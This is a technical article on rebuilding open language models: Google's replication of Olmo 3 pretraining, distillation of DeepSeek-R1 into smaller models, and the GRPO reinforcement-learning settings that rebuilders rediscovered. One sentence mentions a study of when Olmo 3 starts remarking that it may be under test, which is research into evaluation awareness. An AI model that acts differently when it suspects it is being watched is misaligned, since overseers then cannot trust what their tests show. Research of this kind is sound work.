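They began by rebuilding Olmo 3's architecture in MaxText and converting Ai2's weights from step 0, before any training. Then they gave the PyTorch version and their own the same text and compared the predictions. For each position, a model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If *P* is one model's set of probabilities and *Q* the other's, the KL divergence between them is

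$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two versions agree completely and grows as they differ. Google's team measured about 0.0015, roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52.7% of the time. The two versions also had the same most likely token 98.75% of the time on full-length passages. Such small differences are normal when two programs round and order their arithmetic differently.

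This check can catch a misplaced normalization or a scrambled weight matrix, but it only tests how the model computes predictions. A mistake in the data, the optimizer or the gradient calculation would not show up until training.

Matching the data also took some care. Ai2 publishes the text already converted to tokens, and MaxText's documentation explains how to copy the files to Google's servers. At four bytes per token, the pretraining data comes to about 24 terabytes. The documentation warns that the files are plain streams of numbers, although their extension suggests a standard format for numerical data. Ai2's code joins all the documents end to end and cuts them into passages of 8,192 tokens, so a passage can begin in the middle of one document and end in the middle of another. It drops the few tokens left over at the end of each file. Google's engineers copied both steps and ported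 the filter for repetitive text directly from Ai2's code.

Pretraining ran for 1.41 million steps of about 4.2 million tokens each, or 5.93 trillion tokens. By the compute rule, that is about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, so this small model took roughly four fifths as much computation as GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020.

The copy's loss followed Ai2's published curve throughout pretraining and ended at the same level. The copy also matched the original on held-out evaluation after both pretraining and midtraining.

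It did so despite two small departures from the original recipe. Ai2 had planned its learning rate for 5 trillion tokens, with a gradual decline along a cosine curve. Halfway through that schedule, it stretched the rest so that the run would reach 5.93 trillion. Google used a single cosine curve for the full length:

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\min}+\frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

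Here *t* is the number of tokens so far, *T* is the total, and the learning rate *η* falls from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that. After 2.5 trillion tokens, Ai2's rate was 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. If Google kept Ai2's starting and final rates, its rate at that point would have been about 1.98 × 10⁻⁴, a fifth higher. The two rates would be equal again by the end of training. Since the final results agreed, a rebuilding team could apparently get the schedule somewhat wrong without harming the model.

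Google's other departure was to use the publicly released data mix. Amirkhanyan and colleagues count this as a simplification, which suggests that the public mix differs slightly from the one Ai2 trained the 7B model on.

### The bug that made the copy look better

At one point, Google's model seemed to outperform Ai2's because of a bug in the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model. The apparent gain was memorization.

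Training loss in a run like this one is normally a fair measure of how well the model predicts new text, because each batch is new and the software computes the loss before the model learns from it. If a faulty loader repeats text, the model can partly recall it, and the loss falls even though the model hasn't become better at predicting new text.

The team caught the problem because held-out evaluation showed no such gain. A team that looked only at the training curve might have reported that its software was better than Ai2's. Released logs help rebuilders find faults that make a copy worse, but rebuilders are less likely to investigate a result that makes their copy look better.

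### Machine failures and a shrinking cluster

Failures during OPT's and BLOOM's training had made a great deal of work for those teams. Google's engineers set up their run so that a failure would delay training but could not affect the resulting model. In their loader, the step number, a fixed random seed and the share of the data assigned to a machine completely determine which text comes next. After a crash, the software can find its place in the data from the step number alone.

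They tested this by stopping and resuming a run and comparing it with an uninterrupted run. The difference in loss was 0.000 at every step. When a machine later died during midtraining, the run restarted from its last checkpoint and repeated 127 steps, and the logged loss for those steps was again identical.

At about step 1.05 million, three quarters of the way through pretraining, the team lost three quarters of its chips. The run continued with each remaining chip processing four times as many passages per step, which kept the batch size, and therefore the recipe, the same. Training slowed almost exactly in proportion to the loss of chips. This may be one of the more useful parts of Google's account for someone rebuilding a model with unreliable access to hardware, and it doesn't depend on anything particular to Olmo 3.

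Google did pretraining on its Ironwood chips, at 44.5% hardware utilization, and midtraining on older v5p chips, at 57.4%. Ai2 reached about 43% on GPUs. Google's levels took a lot of tuning, which Amirkhanyan and colleagues say saved about a third of the compute budget.

The team could have trained faster with a less faithful copy of Olmo 3. Each of its layers has 32 attention heads that work with vectors of length 128, but Ironwood chips multiply numbers in blocks of 256 by 256, so vectors that short leave part of each block idle. In a side experiment, the team switched to 16 heads of length 256, which keeps the number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic the same. Training ran 12.4% faster, and the loss was the same over the 120 billion tokens they tried. BigScience had a similar problem with a layer width that suited its GPUs badly. Some numbers in a published architecture were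 chosen to suit the original chips, and a team with different hardware can probably change them.

### What the Google run leaves untested

The main run started from Ai2's initial weights. These are random numbers that contain nothing Ai2's model had learned, so the run still counts as training from scratch. Using the same weights rules out chance differences at the start as an explanation for any later gap between the runs. But the main run did not test whether Google's software could produce good starting weights, and bad starting values were one reason BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trials failed.

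Google's team partly covered this with a second run that started from its own random weights. The run lasted about 50,000 steps, or 3.5% of the full length, and its loss stayed close to Ai2's but slightly below. That was long enough to reveal a fault as severe as the one in BigScience's model, which had failed within the first few thousand steps. It was too short to rule out problems that appear late in training, as happened with GLM-130B.

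The post also lists Ai2's team as co-authors but doesn't describe what they contributed. If Google's engineers could ask the original makers about anything unclear in the files, their success is weaker evidence of how useful the files are on their own. Google's engineers were also unusually well equipped, with their own chips and training software that already worked.

Amirkhanyan and colleagues also have not rebuilt the assistant that people would use. They have written recipes for the long-context stage and for post-training but have not run them. Post-training would be the harder test of the release, because Ai2 itself had to search for new settings each time.

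Other groups have repeated or reused smaller parts of Ai2's work. Hall's *Olmo 7B Replication* describes an attempt by the Marin project to replicate the first OLMo model. It used Ai2's tokenizer and data but a different type of normalization, so it was not a strict replication. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* is a set of checkpoints from a rerun of the first 100 steps of Olmo 3's post-training, with the examples in Ai2's original order. Its makers wanted to see when the model starts to remark that someone may be testing it. Because the data order was public, they could study those steps without repeating the earlier training.

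*OlmoLogic 7B Think* goes further into post-training. Its makers took the checkpoint from just before Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, added logic puzzles to Ai2's recipe, and trained for six days on 56 GPUs. Their model scored 45.1 on one logic benchmark, compared with 15.1 for Ai2's version, and did slightly better in most other areas. The project aimed to improve on Olmo 3, so it can't confirm that the original recipe gives the original result, but it does show that outsiders could run the reinforcement learning stage and produce a good model.

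### A bug that cost Hugging Face a trillion tokens

Open code can still have faults that its developers don't know about. In 2025, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. The *SmolLM3* post links to the training configurations, including the exact data proportions. About 1 trillion tokens into the run, the team found that the model was performing worse than it should. Hugging Face blamed a "subtle tensor parallelism bug" and restarted the run from the beginning.

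Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights among several GPUs. Before training starts, each GPU fills its slice with random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same seed. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), all the GPUs that shared a layer had used the same seed, so their slices started out identical. Parts of a network that start identical and receive identical corrections tend to stay alike, so some of the model's capacity was probably wasted. The fix was to add each GPU's number to the seed.

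The fault was hard to see because the loss still went down. Hugging Face had used Nanotron, its training library, for earlier models and describes it as battle-tested. The same library had caused another problem in the SmolLM3 run, where a data loader built an index that grew with the number of training steps and kept slowing the training down. The team replaced it with a different loader.

SmolLM3 was a new model, so its makers had no earlier run of the same design to compare it with. A team replicating an open model has such a run and might notice a fault like this much sooner, but only if it generates its own starting weights. Google's main run loaded Ai2's starting weights, so only the short second run could have exposed the bug.

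## How much of DeepSeek-R1 was reproduced by training on its own outputs?

Several groups trained smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the best of these performed almost as well as the small models DeepSeek had made the same way. None of these projects rebuilt R1 itself. Hugging Face, which set out to reproduce the whole training process, declared the first of its three steps complete in May 2025. By June 2026 it had not announced finishing either of the other two.

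### What DeepSeek released and what it kept back

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, of R1-Zero (a forerunner trained by reinforcement learning alone) and of six distilled models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The distilled models are existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek also published a paper and code for running the models, but withheld the training data, the training code and many of the settings. When Hugging Face launched its reproduction, its list of open questions included how DeepSeek had assembled its reasoning data and which settings suit models of different sizes.

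Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek later added some of the missing technical details, including the kinds of training data, after reviewers for the journal *Nature* commented on the R1 paper. One reviewer was Lewis Tunstall, who worked on Hugging Face's reproduction.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the training settings for the distilled models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek used a starting learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 examples. Replication teams had to choose their settings without these figures. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of replication attempts, found that the teams commonly used learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 96 or 128. The revised paper also announces a public release of the training data, but it has "xxx" in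 place of the web address.

### Open-R1 finished one step of three

TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) reported that the Open-R1 team aimed to replicate R1 in a few weeks, partly on a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The team planned to copy the distilled models first, then reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally take a pretrained model through every stage, but the first step alone took four months.

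Hugging Face first checked whether it could reproduce DeepSeek's published scores. The hardest case was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high school mathematics competition. Hugging Face sampled 64 answers to each problem and averaged the results. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 50.8%, compared with the 55.5% DeepSeek had reported, and the 70B model scored 63.0%, compared with 70.0%.

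Hugging Face suspected that DeepSeek had sampled a different number of answers, but DeepSeek reports in its revised paper that it too sampled 64 per AIME problem. With that many answers to each of 30 problems, random variation should move a score by only about one point, so a seven-point gap probably has another cause, such as the prompt or how the software extracts the final answer.

R1 was hard to run because it has 671 billion parameters. It fit on two servers with eight H100s each, but could work on only eight problems at a time before the memory for unfinished answers filled up. With four servers it could handle 32. Hugging Face found that R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens and that some ran past 20,000. The team first sent problems in batches, which left many GPUs idle while the slowest answer in each batch finished. It fixed this by sending a new problem whenever an old one was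 done. The team spent a week on such adjustments.

On May 26, 2025, Hugging Face released a dataset of 350,000 of R1's reasoning traces and a 7B model trained on them, and declared step one complete. It had started from the same Qwen model as DeepSeek and tested both results itself:

| Test | Open-R1's 7B model (%) | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500, easier competition mathematics | 89.0 | 93.5 |
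| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Open-R1's model led on AIME by less than half a problem, and it would trail DeepSeek's own figure of 55.5%. On MATH-500, it fell short by about 22 problems out of 500, which is harder to attribute to chance. The copy is close overall, but closer on some benchmarks than on others.

The project's news log ends with that announcement and has no entry for a finished reproduction of R1-Zero or of the full process. Hugging Face had, however, written software for the second step, and within days of the launch it had added DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm to its public training library. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed 190 code changes by 42 people and no formal release. In June 2026, the Hacker News user Tiberium wrote in the thread *Open Reproduction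 of DeepSeek-R1* that the last update was over a year old and that the team seemed to have stopped at step one.

### How to distill R1, step by step

A team first collects problems with known answers. Many of the mathematics datasets take their problems from the same public collection, NuminaMath, so counting each project as a separate replication overstates their independence.

The team then has R1 solve each problem, often several times. For its first large dataset, Hugging Face generated two to four solutions for each of 220,000 problems.

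Next, software checks the final answers. For mathematics it compares R1's result with the known one, and for programming it runs R1's code on test cases. Simple rules can reject correct answers that are written differently from the known ones. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the startup Bespoke Labs kept 25% of R1's solutions when it checked mathematics by rules, but 73% when it used an OpenAI model to judge them. Some of that increase could also come from the judge accepting wrong answers. Hugging Face used a Llama model as the judge for 12% of its samples.

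The team can then filter for difficulty. Light-R1 had a small model attempt a million mathematics problems and sent R1 only the roughly 76,000 that the small model usually failed. It later selected about 3,000 of these that were hard even for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model and that R1 solved only some of the time. Hugging Face also found that a subset of 94,000 problems gave better results than its full set of 220,000, possibly because the rest were easier.

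Finally, the team fine-tunes an existing model on the remaining traces. Training uses the same loss as pretraining, but computes it only on R1's tokens, not the problem's. The model learns to predict R1's reasoning one token at a time, including the places where R1 identifies a mistake and starts over.

For Open-R1, the starting model also had to cope with much longer texts than its makers had designed it for. Qwen models use rotary position encoding, as GPT-NeoX-20B does. For a token at position *m*, the encoding rotates the *i*-th pair of numbers in a vector of length *d* by the angle

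$$m\,\theta^{-2i/d}$$

Hugging Face set the constant *θ* to 300,000, which let the team train on traces of up to 32,768 tokens. A larger *θ* slows most of the rotations, which helps the model track positions in a long text.

Outsiders could not copy DeepSeek's own procedure exactly. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples used to train the distilled models came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training. DeepSeek did not release that checkpoint, so the rebuilders sampled the finished R1 instead. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing and translation. Most of the rebuilders left these out and concentrated on mathematics and code.

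### How the distilled models compare

The projects reported the scores below themselves, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues collected most of them. "Instruct" marks a model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

| Project | Training examples | Starting model | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, distilled 7B | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 |
| Open-R1, May 2025 | 350,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.7 |
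| Open-R1, February 2025 | 94,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 36.7 |
| OpenThoughts, 7B | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek, distilled 32B | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts, 32B | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| s1, version 1.1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7 |

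Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in the table mean little. Light-R1 and DeepSeek's 32B model are effectively tied, although Light-R1 used a tenth as many examples. Light-R1 started from an Instruct model, however, and the survey cites evidence that such models learn more efficiently from this kind of training.

The most surprising results come from LIMO and s1, which both got a 32B model to around 57% with about a thousand carefully chosen examples. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples added only another 15 points or so. A model is unlikely to learn competition mathematics from LIMO's 817 solutions, so Qwen had probably learned most of the necessary mathematics in earlier training, and the examples probably taught it to work at length and check itself. LIMO also used solutions from human experts and other models, so it is not purely a distillation of R1.

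Smaller models seem to need far more examples. OpenThoughts' 7B model scored 31.3% after training on 114,000 examples, less than half the score of its 32B model.

Secondary accounts of these projects don't always agree. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, describe LIMO's starting model as a 7B model. This is almost certainly a mistake, since it would mean that training on 817 examples had beaten training on DeepSeek's 800,000 at the same model size. They also say the OpenThoughts 32B model beat DeepSeek's on MATH-500, but the survey lists it at 90.6% and DeepSeek's at 94.3%. The two accounts may rely on different measurements of DeepSeek's model.

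### Test questions in the training data

Light-R1 reports that some MATH-500 problems were in several popular training datasets, including those of OpenThoughts, Open-R1 and Bespoke Labs. A model trained on these datasets may score well on MATH-500 partly because its training data contained some of the questions, so a high score is weak evidence of reasoning ability.

Hugging Face's repository includes a script to keep test questions out of the training data. The script, based on the s1 project's method, removes any training problem that shares eight consecutive words with a test question. Such filters miss reworded questions, as DeepSeek acknowledges about its own filter, which looks for ten consecutive words.

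Newer tests offer a better check. The 2025 AIME took place after Alibaba had released the Qwen2.5 models. R1 itself scored about 75% on it, down from 79.8% on the 2024 contest, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 80% on both, so the new problems weren't much harder for strong models. Most of the distilled models lost more ground:

- OpenThoughts' 32B model fell from 68.0% to 49.3%.
- LIMO fell from 57.1% to 44.5%.
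- Light-R1 fell from 73.0% to 64.3%.
- s1 fell from 56.7% to 50.0%.

Open-R1's February model rose instead, from 36.7% to 40.0%. With only 30 problems a year, none of these changes is conclusive on its own. The 2024 problems may have leaked into some of the training data, or the distilled models may have learned patterns that work less well on new problems. Either way, the 2024 scores probably make the copies look somewhat closer to R1 than they are.

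### Does imitation copy only the style?

In 2023, many researchers doubted that this kind of training could transfer much ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the resulting models about as good as ChatGPT, but automatic tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The models had learned to sound confident and well organized, but were no more accurate. The team concluded that developers would do better to build stronger pretrained models.

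The R1 distillations show that imitation can transfer more than style. An AIME answer is a number marked right or wrong, so a model can't earn points by sounding like R1. Three things had changed by 2025: R1's traces contain the full working as well as a polished answer, the teams discarded many traces with wrong results, and the Qwen models started out much better than any model available to Gudibande and colleagues.

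Most of the 2023 study's findings still hold. Its imitation models improved on a narrow task when the training examples targeted it, and the R1 projects targeted mathematics and programming. The study's emphasis on the pretrained model also fits LIMO's result well. But its pessimism about the amount of data needed no longer holds. Gudibande and colleagues thought imitation would need an unwieldy amount to match a strong model broadly, but a few thousand to a few hundred thousand good traces produced large gains in competition mathematics.

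### Copying R1's answers is not rebuilding R1

All of these projects relied on R1's answers, so they tested whether a team can collect problems, check solutions and fine-tune a model someone else had pretrained, not whether anyone could make another R1. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text Ai2 used to pretrain its 7B Olmo 3 model.

An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* suggests how much the teacher contributes to a distilled model. DeepSeek trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's traces, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The distilled model built from the same starting point reached 72.6%. A team that can match that score using R1's traces might still fall more than 25 points short without them. Other groups tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning directly, which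 is a much better test of rebuilding.

The teams also used other AI models to judge answers and estimate how hard problems were, and the Light-R1 team used DeepSeek's small distilled models as filters. People rebuilding without working AI systems would have neither these models nor the teacher. Even DeepSeek may have benefited indirectly from a stronger model. It reports that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them on purpose.

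A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already shown how tempting it is to train on the outputs of the model being replicated. In October 2024, Qin, Li and colleagues published the first part of *O1 Replication Journey*, an attempt to work out how OpenAI had built o1, its first reasoning model. They had a model explore solutions as a branching tree, then turned the trees into long worked examples that included mistakes and corrections. A model trained on 327 of these examples scored about eight points higher on a mathematics test than one trained on ordinary solutions.

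A month later, Huang, Zou and colleagues from the same group published a second part, in which they simply trained a Qwen model on tens of thousands of solutions sampled from o1. The model outperformed o1-preview, the early version of o1, on AIME problems. They were uneasy about this success and called it a possible "bitter lesson". They warned that a team that distills can get impressive scores without learning how to create the ability, and that it depends on someone else to produce the next teacher. This is the most serious problem with distillation for rebuilding, because the team never has to acquire the knowledge it would need if the teacher disappeared.

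They also warned that a student can't go far beyond its teacher, but that limit isn't strict. Hugging Face trained a 32B model on R1's solutions to competitive programming problems and reports that the model beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. This was one narrow subject, though, and the training still depended on R1's solutions.

The strongest defense of the distillation projects is that much of what they produced no longer depends on R1. Reinforcement learning needs problems with answers that a program can check, but it doesn't need reasoning traces. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a later reinforcement learning project, used 129,000 training problems, 72,000 of which came mostly from Open-R1's mathematics dataset. Another group filtered the Open-R1 and OpenThoughts datasets into a collection for reinforcement learning.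 Hugging Face's training library and answer-checking software are also public.

Open-R1's 350,000 saved traces would also be useful if R1 were lost. At R1's average length, they come to roughly 2 billion tokens, or perhaps 8 gigabytes of text, which fits on a memory stick. A team with the traces and a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B could probably train a model that solves about half of the AIME 2024 problems. The team still couldn't make a new R1, and without the Qwen weights it would have to start with pretraining.

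## Which details of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning had to be rediscovered?

DeepSeek published the algorithm it used to train R1-Zero, but the algorithm alone did not reproduce its results. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran it on Qwen2.5-32B, the resulting model solved 30% of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025), published two months after R1's release, describes how the researchers raised their score to 50%. The missing details were small choices, such as how far a single update can move the model and what to do with answers that run past the length limit. DeepSeek has since disclosed many of its settings, and they often differ from the ones the rebuilders chose.

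### How GRPO works

The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each practice problem, the model writes a group of answers (16 in DeepSeek's runs). A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward *r* lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

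$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big]$$

Here *G* is the number of answers in the group, and *ρ* is the probability of an answer under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising the value of the whole expression makes better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. Clipping removes any benefit from pushing a good answer's ratio further above 1 + *ε* or a bad answer's further below 1 − *ε*. The last term, with weight *β*, penalizes drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model. *D* estimates the KL divergence, which Google's team also used to compare its copy of Olmo 3 with the original.

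If a model answers a problem four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the update pushes the right answer up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Generating the answers has used GPU time, but the model learns nothing from comparing them. This becomes more common as training succeeds. With 16 answers per problem, if the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all 16 answers are right in 19% of groups. At 99%, they are all right in 85% of groups.

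The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a unit, but training software works token by token, so rebuilders had to choose how to spread an answer's advantage over its tokens. Most followed an earlier DeepSeek paper, which averages over the tokens within each answer first, and this method had side effects.

### Five rebuilds

Other groups besides Yu and colleagues also tried. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced GRPO with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten different pretrained models with one simple recipe. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for biases in the GRPO formula and named the corrected version Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was a much smaller demonstration, which Ji and colleagues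 summarize in their review of replications.

| Project | Starting model | Practice problems | Reported result | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 in mathematics | 50% on AIME 2024 | Clipping, unanimous groups and overlong answers all matter |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 32B | 129,000 in mathematics and reasoning | 32B model beats DeepSeek's Qwen-32B run on three benchmarks | Plain PPO works with the right setting |
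| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten models, from 0.5B to 32B | About 8,000 in mathematics | Average scores rise for all ten | Format rewards and badly matched problems hold weak models back |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Harder problems from the MATH dataset | 43.3% on AIME 2024 | GRPO favors long wrong answers |
| TinyZero | A 3B model | Arithmetic and logic puzzles | The model starts to correct itself | The behavior can appear in small models |

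DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero allow the closest comparison with DeepSeek, because DeepSeek later published the settings for its own run on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Setting for the 32B run | DeepSeek | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per problem | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Answers per round of sampling | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates to the model per round | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
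| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 | None | None |

Yu and colleagues had arrived at almost the same batch arrangement as DeepSeek. The table also shows that Hu and colleagues used about twice as many answers in training as DeepSeek, although they report, in one of the headline claims, that they needed only a tenth of the training steps. Their 1,200 steps used 8,192 answers each, or nearly 10 million in total, while DeepSeek's roughly 10,000 steps used 512 each, or about 5 million.

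### DAPO's path from 30 to 50

Yu and colleagues added their fixes one after another and measured the score on AIME 2024 each time.

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 | 1 |
| Replace unanimous groups | 50 | 8 |
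| DeepSeek's run, for comparison | 47 | |

Each gain depends on the fixes already in place, so a different order could give different numbers. The smallest gains may also be noise. The team averaged 32 answers to each of the 30 problems, which leaves a sampling error of up to 1.6 points in each score, not counting random variation in the training run. The 20-point total gain is far too large for sampling error to explain.

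SimpleRL-Zoo offers a rough check on the first row. Zeng and colleagues trained the same 32B model with GRPO on their own 8,000 problems, and it averaged 27.2% over 32 attempts. Since two teams with different data both ended up near 30%, ByteDance's low starting score was probably due to something missing from DeepSeek's paper that the rebuilders needed, rather than a mistake by ByteDance.

DAPO's three-point lead over DeepSeek amounts to about one AIME problem. Yu and colleagues also trained their model only on mathematics, the subject of the test, whereas DeepSeek had trained its model on programming and science as well. They seem to have matched DeepSeek's result rather than beaten it.

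### How far one update can go

Yu and colleagues saw the model's entropy collapse in plain GRPO runs. Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are. As it fell, the answers in some groups became nearly identical, which made the model less likely to discover better approaches.

They traced the problem to the usual clipping limit, *ε* = 0.2. Under this limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive disappears. An unusual word that starts a promising line of reasoning therefore becomes more likely only very slowly. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. This kept entropy up, although in any single round it raised the ceiling for the 0.01 token only from 0.012 to 0.0128.

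DeepSeek had gone much further, setting *ε* to 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, according to its revised paper. At that value, an unlikely token can become 11 times as likely before clipping stops it. The lower limit would be −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. DeepSeek says that a low value cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one risks instability. It credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the large clipping range.

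The DAPO team was therefore right that the standard upper limit was too tight. It kept the lower limit because it expected a looser one to drive some tokens' probabilities to zero and leave the model with too few options. DeepSeek's training worked without a lower limit, so that expectation was apparently wrong, or at least too general. However, DeepSeek doesn't list a clipping value for R1-Zero or for the Qwen-32B run, so nobody outside the company can be sure that *ε* = 10 explains the gap between 30 and 47.

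Hu and colleagues avoided the issue by updating the model only once per round of sampling, so the ratio was 1 at every update and clipping had no effect.

### Answers that run too long

Training software limits the length of answers and by default counts a cut-off answer as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first left cut-off answers out of the update, which raised the score by six points. They then added a length penalty that rises linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to a full point at 20,480. Ji and colleagues also left out cut-off answers when they trained a 1.5B model with a limit of 24,000 tokens.

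DeepSeek allowed its models longer answers. The limit was 32,768 tokens for the Qwen-32B run. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek raised it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, and reports that both accuracy and answer length jumped at that point.

The doubling of the answer-length limit during training affects how to interpret R1-Zero's best-known result. DeepSeek describes the steady growth in answer length as the model's own adaptation, and it reports that the word "wait" became much more common after step 8,000, roughly when the limit doubled. The longer limit may have allowed the new behavior, or the timing may be a coincidence. Readers of the original paper could not have raised this question because the paper did not mention the change.

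Liu and colleagues found another possible reason for the growth, in the way GRPO averages over tokens. It divides an answer's advantage by the answer's length, so each token gets a share of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where |*o*| is the number of tokens. Take a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58. If it has 500 tokens, each one gets a push of −0.00116. If it has 5,000, each gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For right answers, the same division favors short ones. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found the same bias and showed that training on wrong answers contributes much of it.

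Yu and colleagues fixed this bias by averaging over all the tokens in the group, and Liu and colleagues by dividing by a constant. Neither fix improved accuracy much. The first added one point in DAPO's table, and the main effect of the second, in tests on a 1.5B model, was to make wrong answers much shorter. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated one of its own GRPO experiments with the corrected formula and found the same trends, so the bias doesn't invalidate every earlier result.

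A team rebuilding R1 could also pick up the bias from borrowed code. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five public implementations they checked do, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every passage has the same length.

Liu and colleagues think this bias may have helped lengthen R1-Zero's answers. DeepSeek's revised formula still doesn't show how the software weights tokens, so this has been neither confirmed nor ruled out.

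### Which problems to practice on

The largest gain in DAPO came from discarding problems whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, and sampling others until the batch was full. This meant generating answers that went unused, but the model needed fewer updates, and total training time hardly changed.

Other teams reached similar conclusions by sorting the problems in advance. Hu and colleagues used a language model to estimate how often each problem could be solved and removed those that were too easy or never solved. Near the end, they trained for 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that their 32B model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts. Zeng and colleagues found that training fails if the problems are too hard for the starting model, and chose easier sets for weaker models. Ji and colleagues compared three sets on which their 1.5B model initially earned average rewards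 of 0.58, 0.50 and 0.17. The first set, which contained problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others, worked best.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also weights problems by difficulty, though less obviously. Without the division, the average size of an advantage is 0.5 for a problem with eight right answers out of 16 and 0.12 for a problem with only one, so the harder problem has about 23% as much influence. With the division, the averages are 1 and 0.48, so it has 48% as much. Liu and colleagues call this a bias and removed the division.

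*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, states that such lopsided problems get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the lone right answer, whose advantage is 3.87, but not of the group as a whole. The guide recommends Dr. GRPO when a model's answers keep getting longer but not more accurate. DeepSeek still divides by the standard deviation in its revised paper, so a team can evidently get good results either way.

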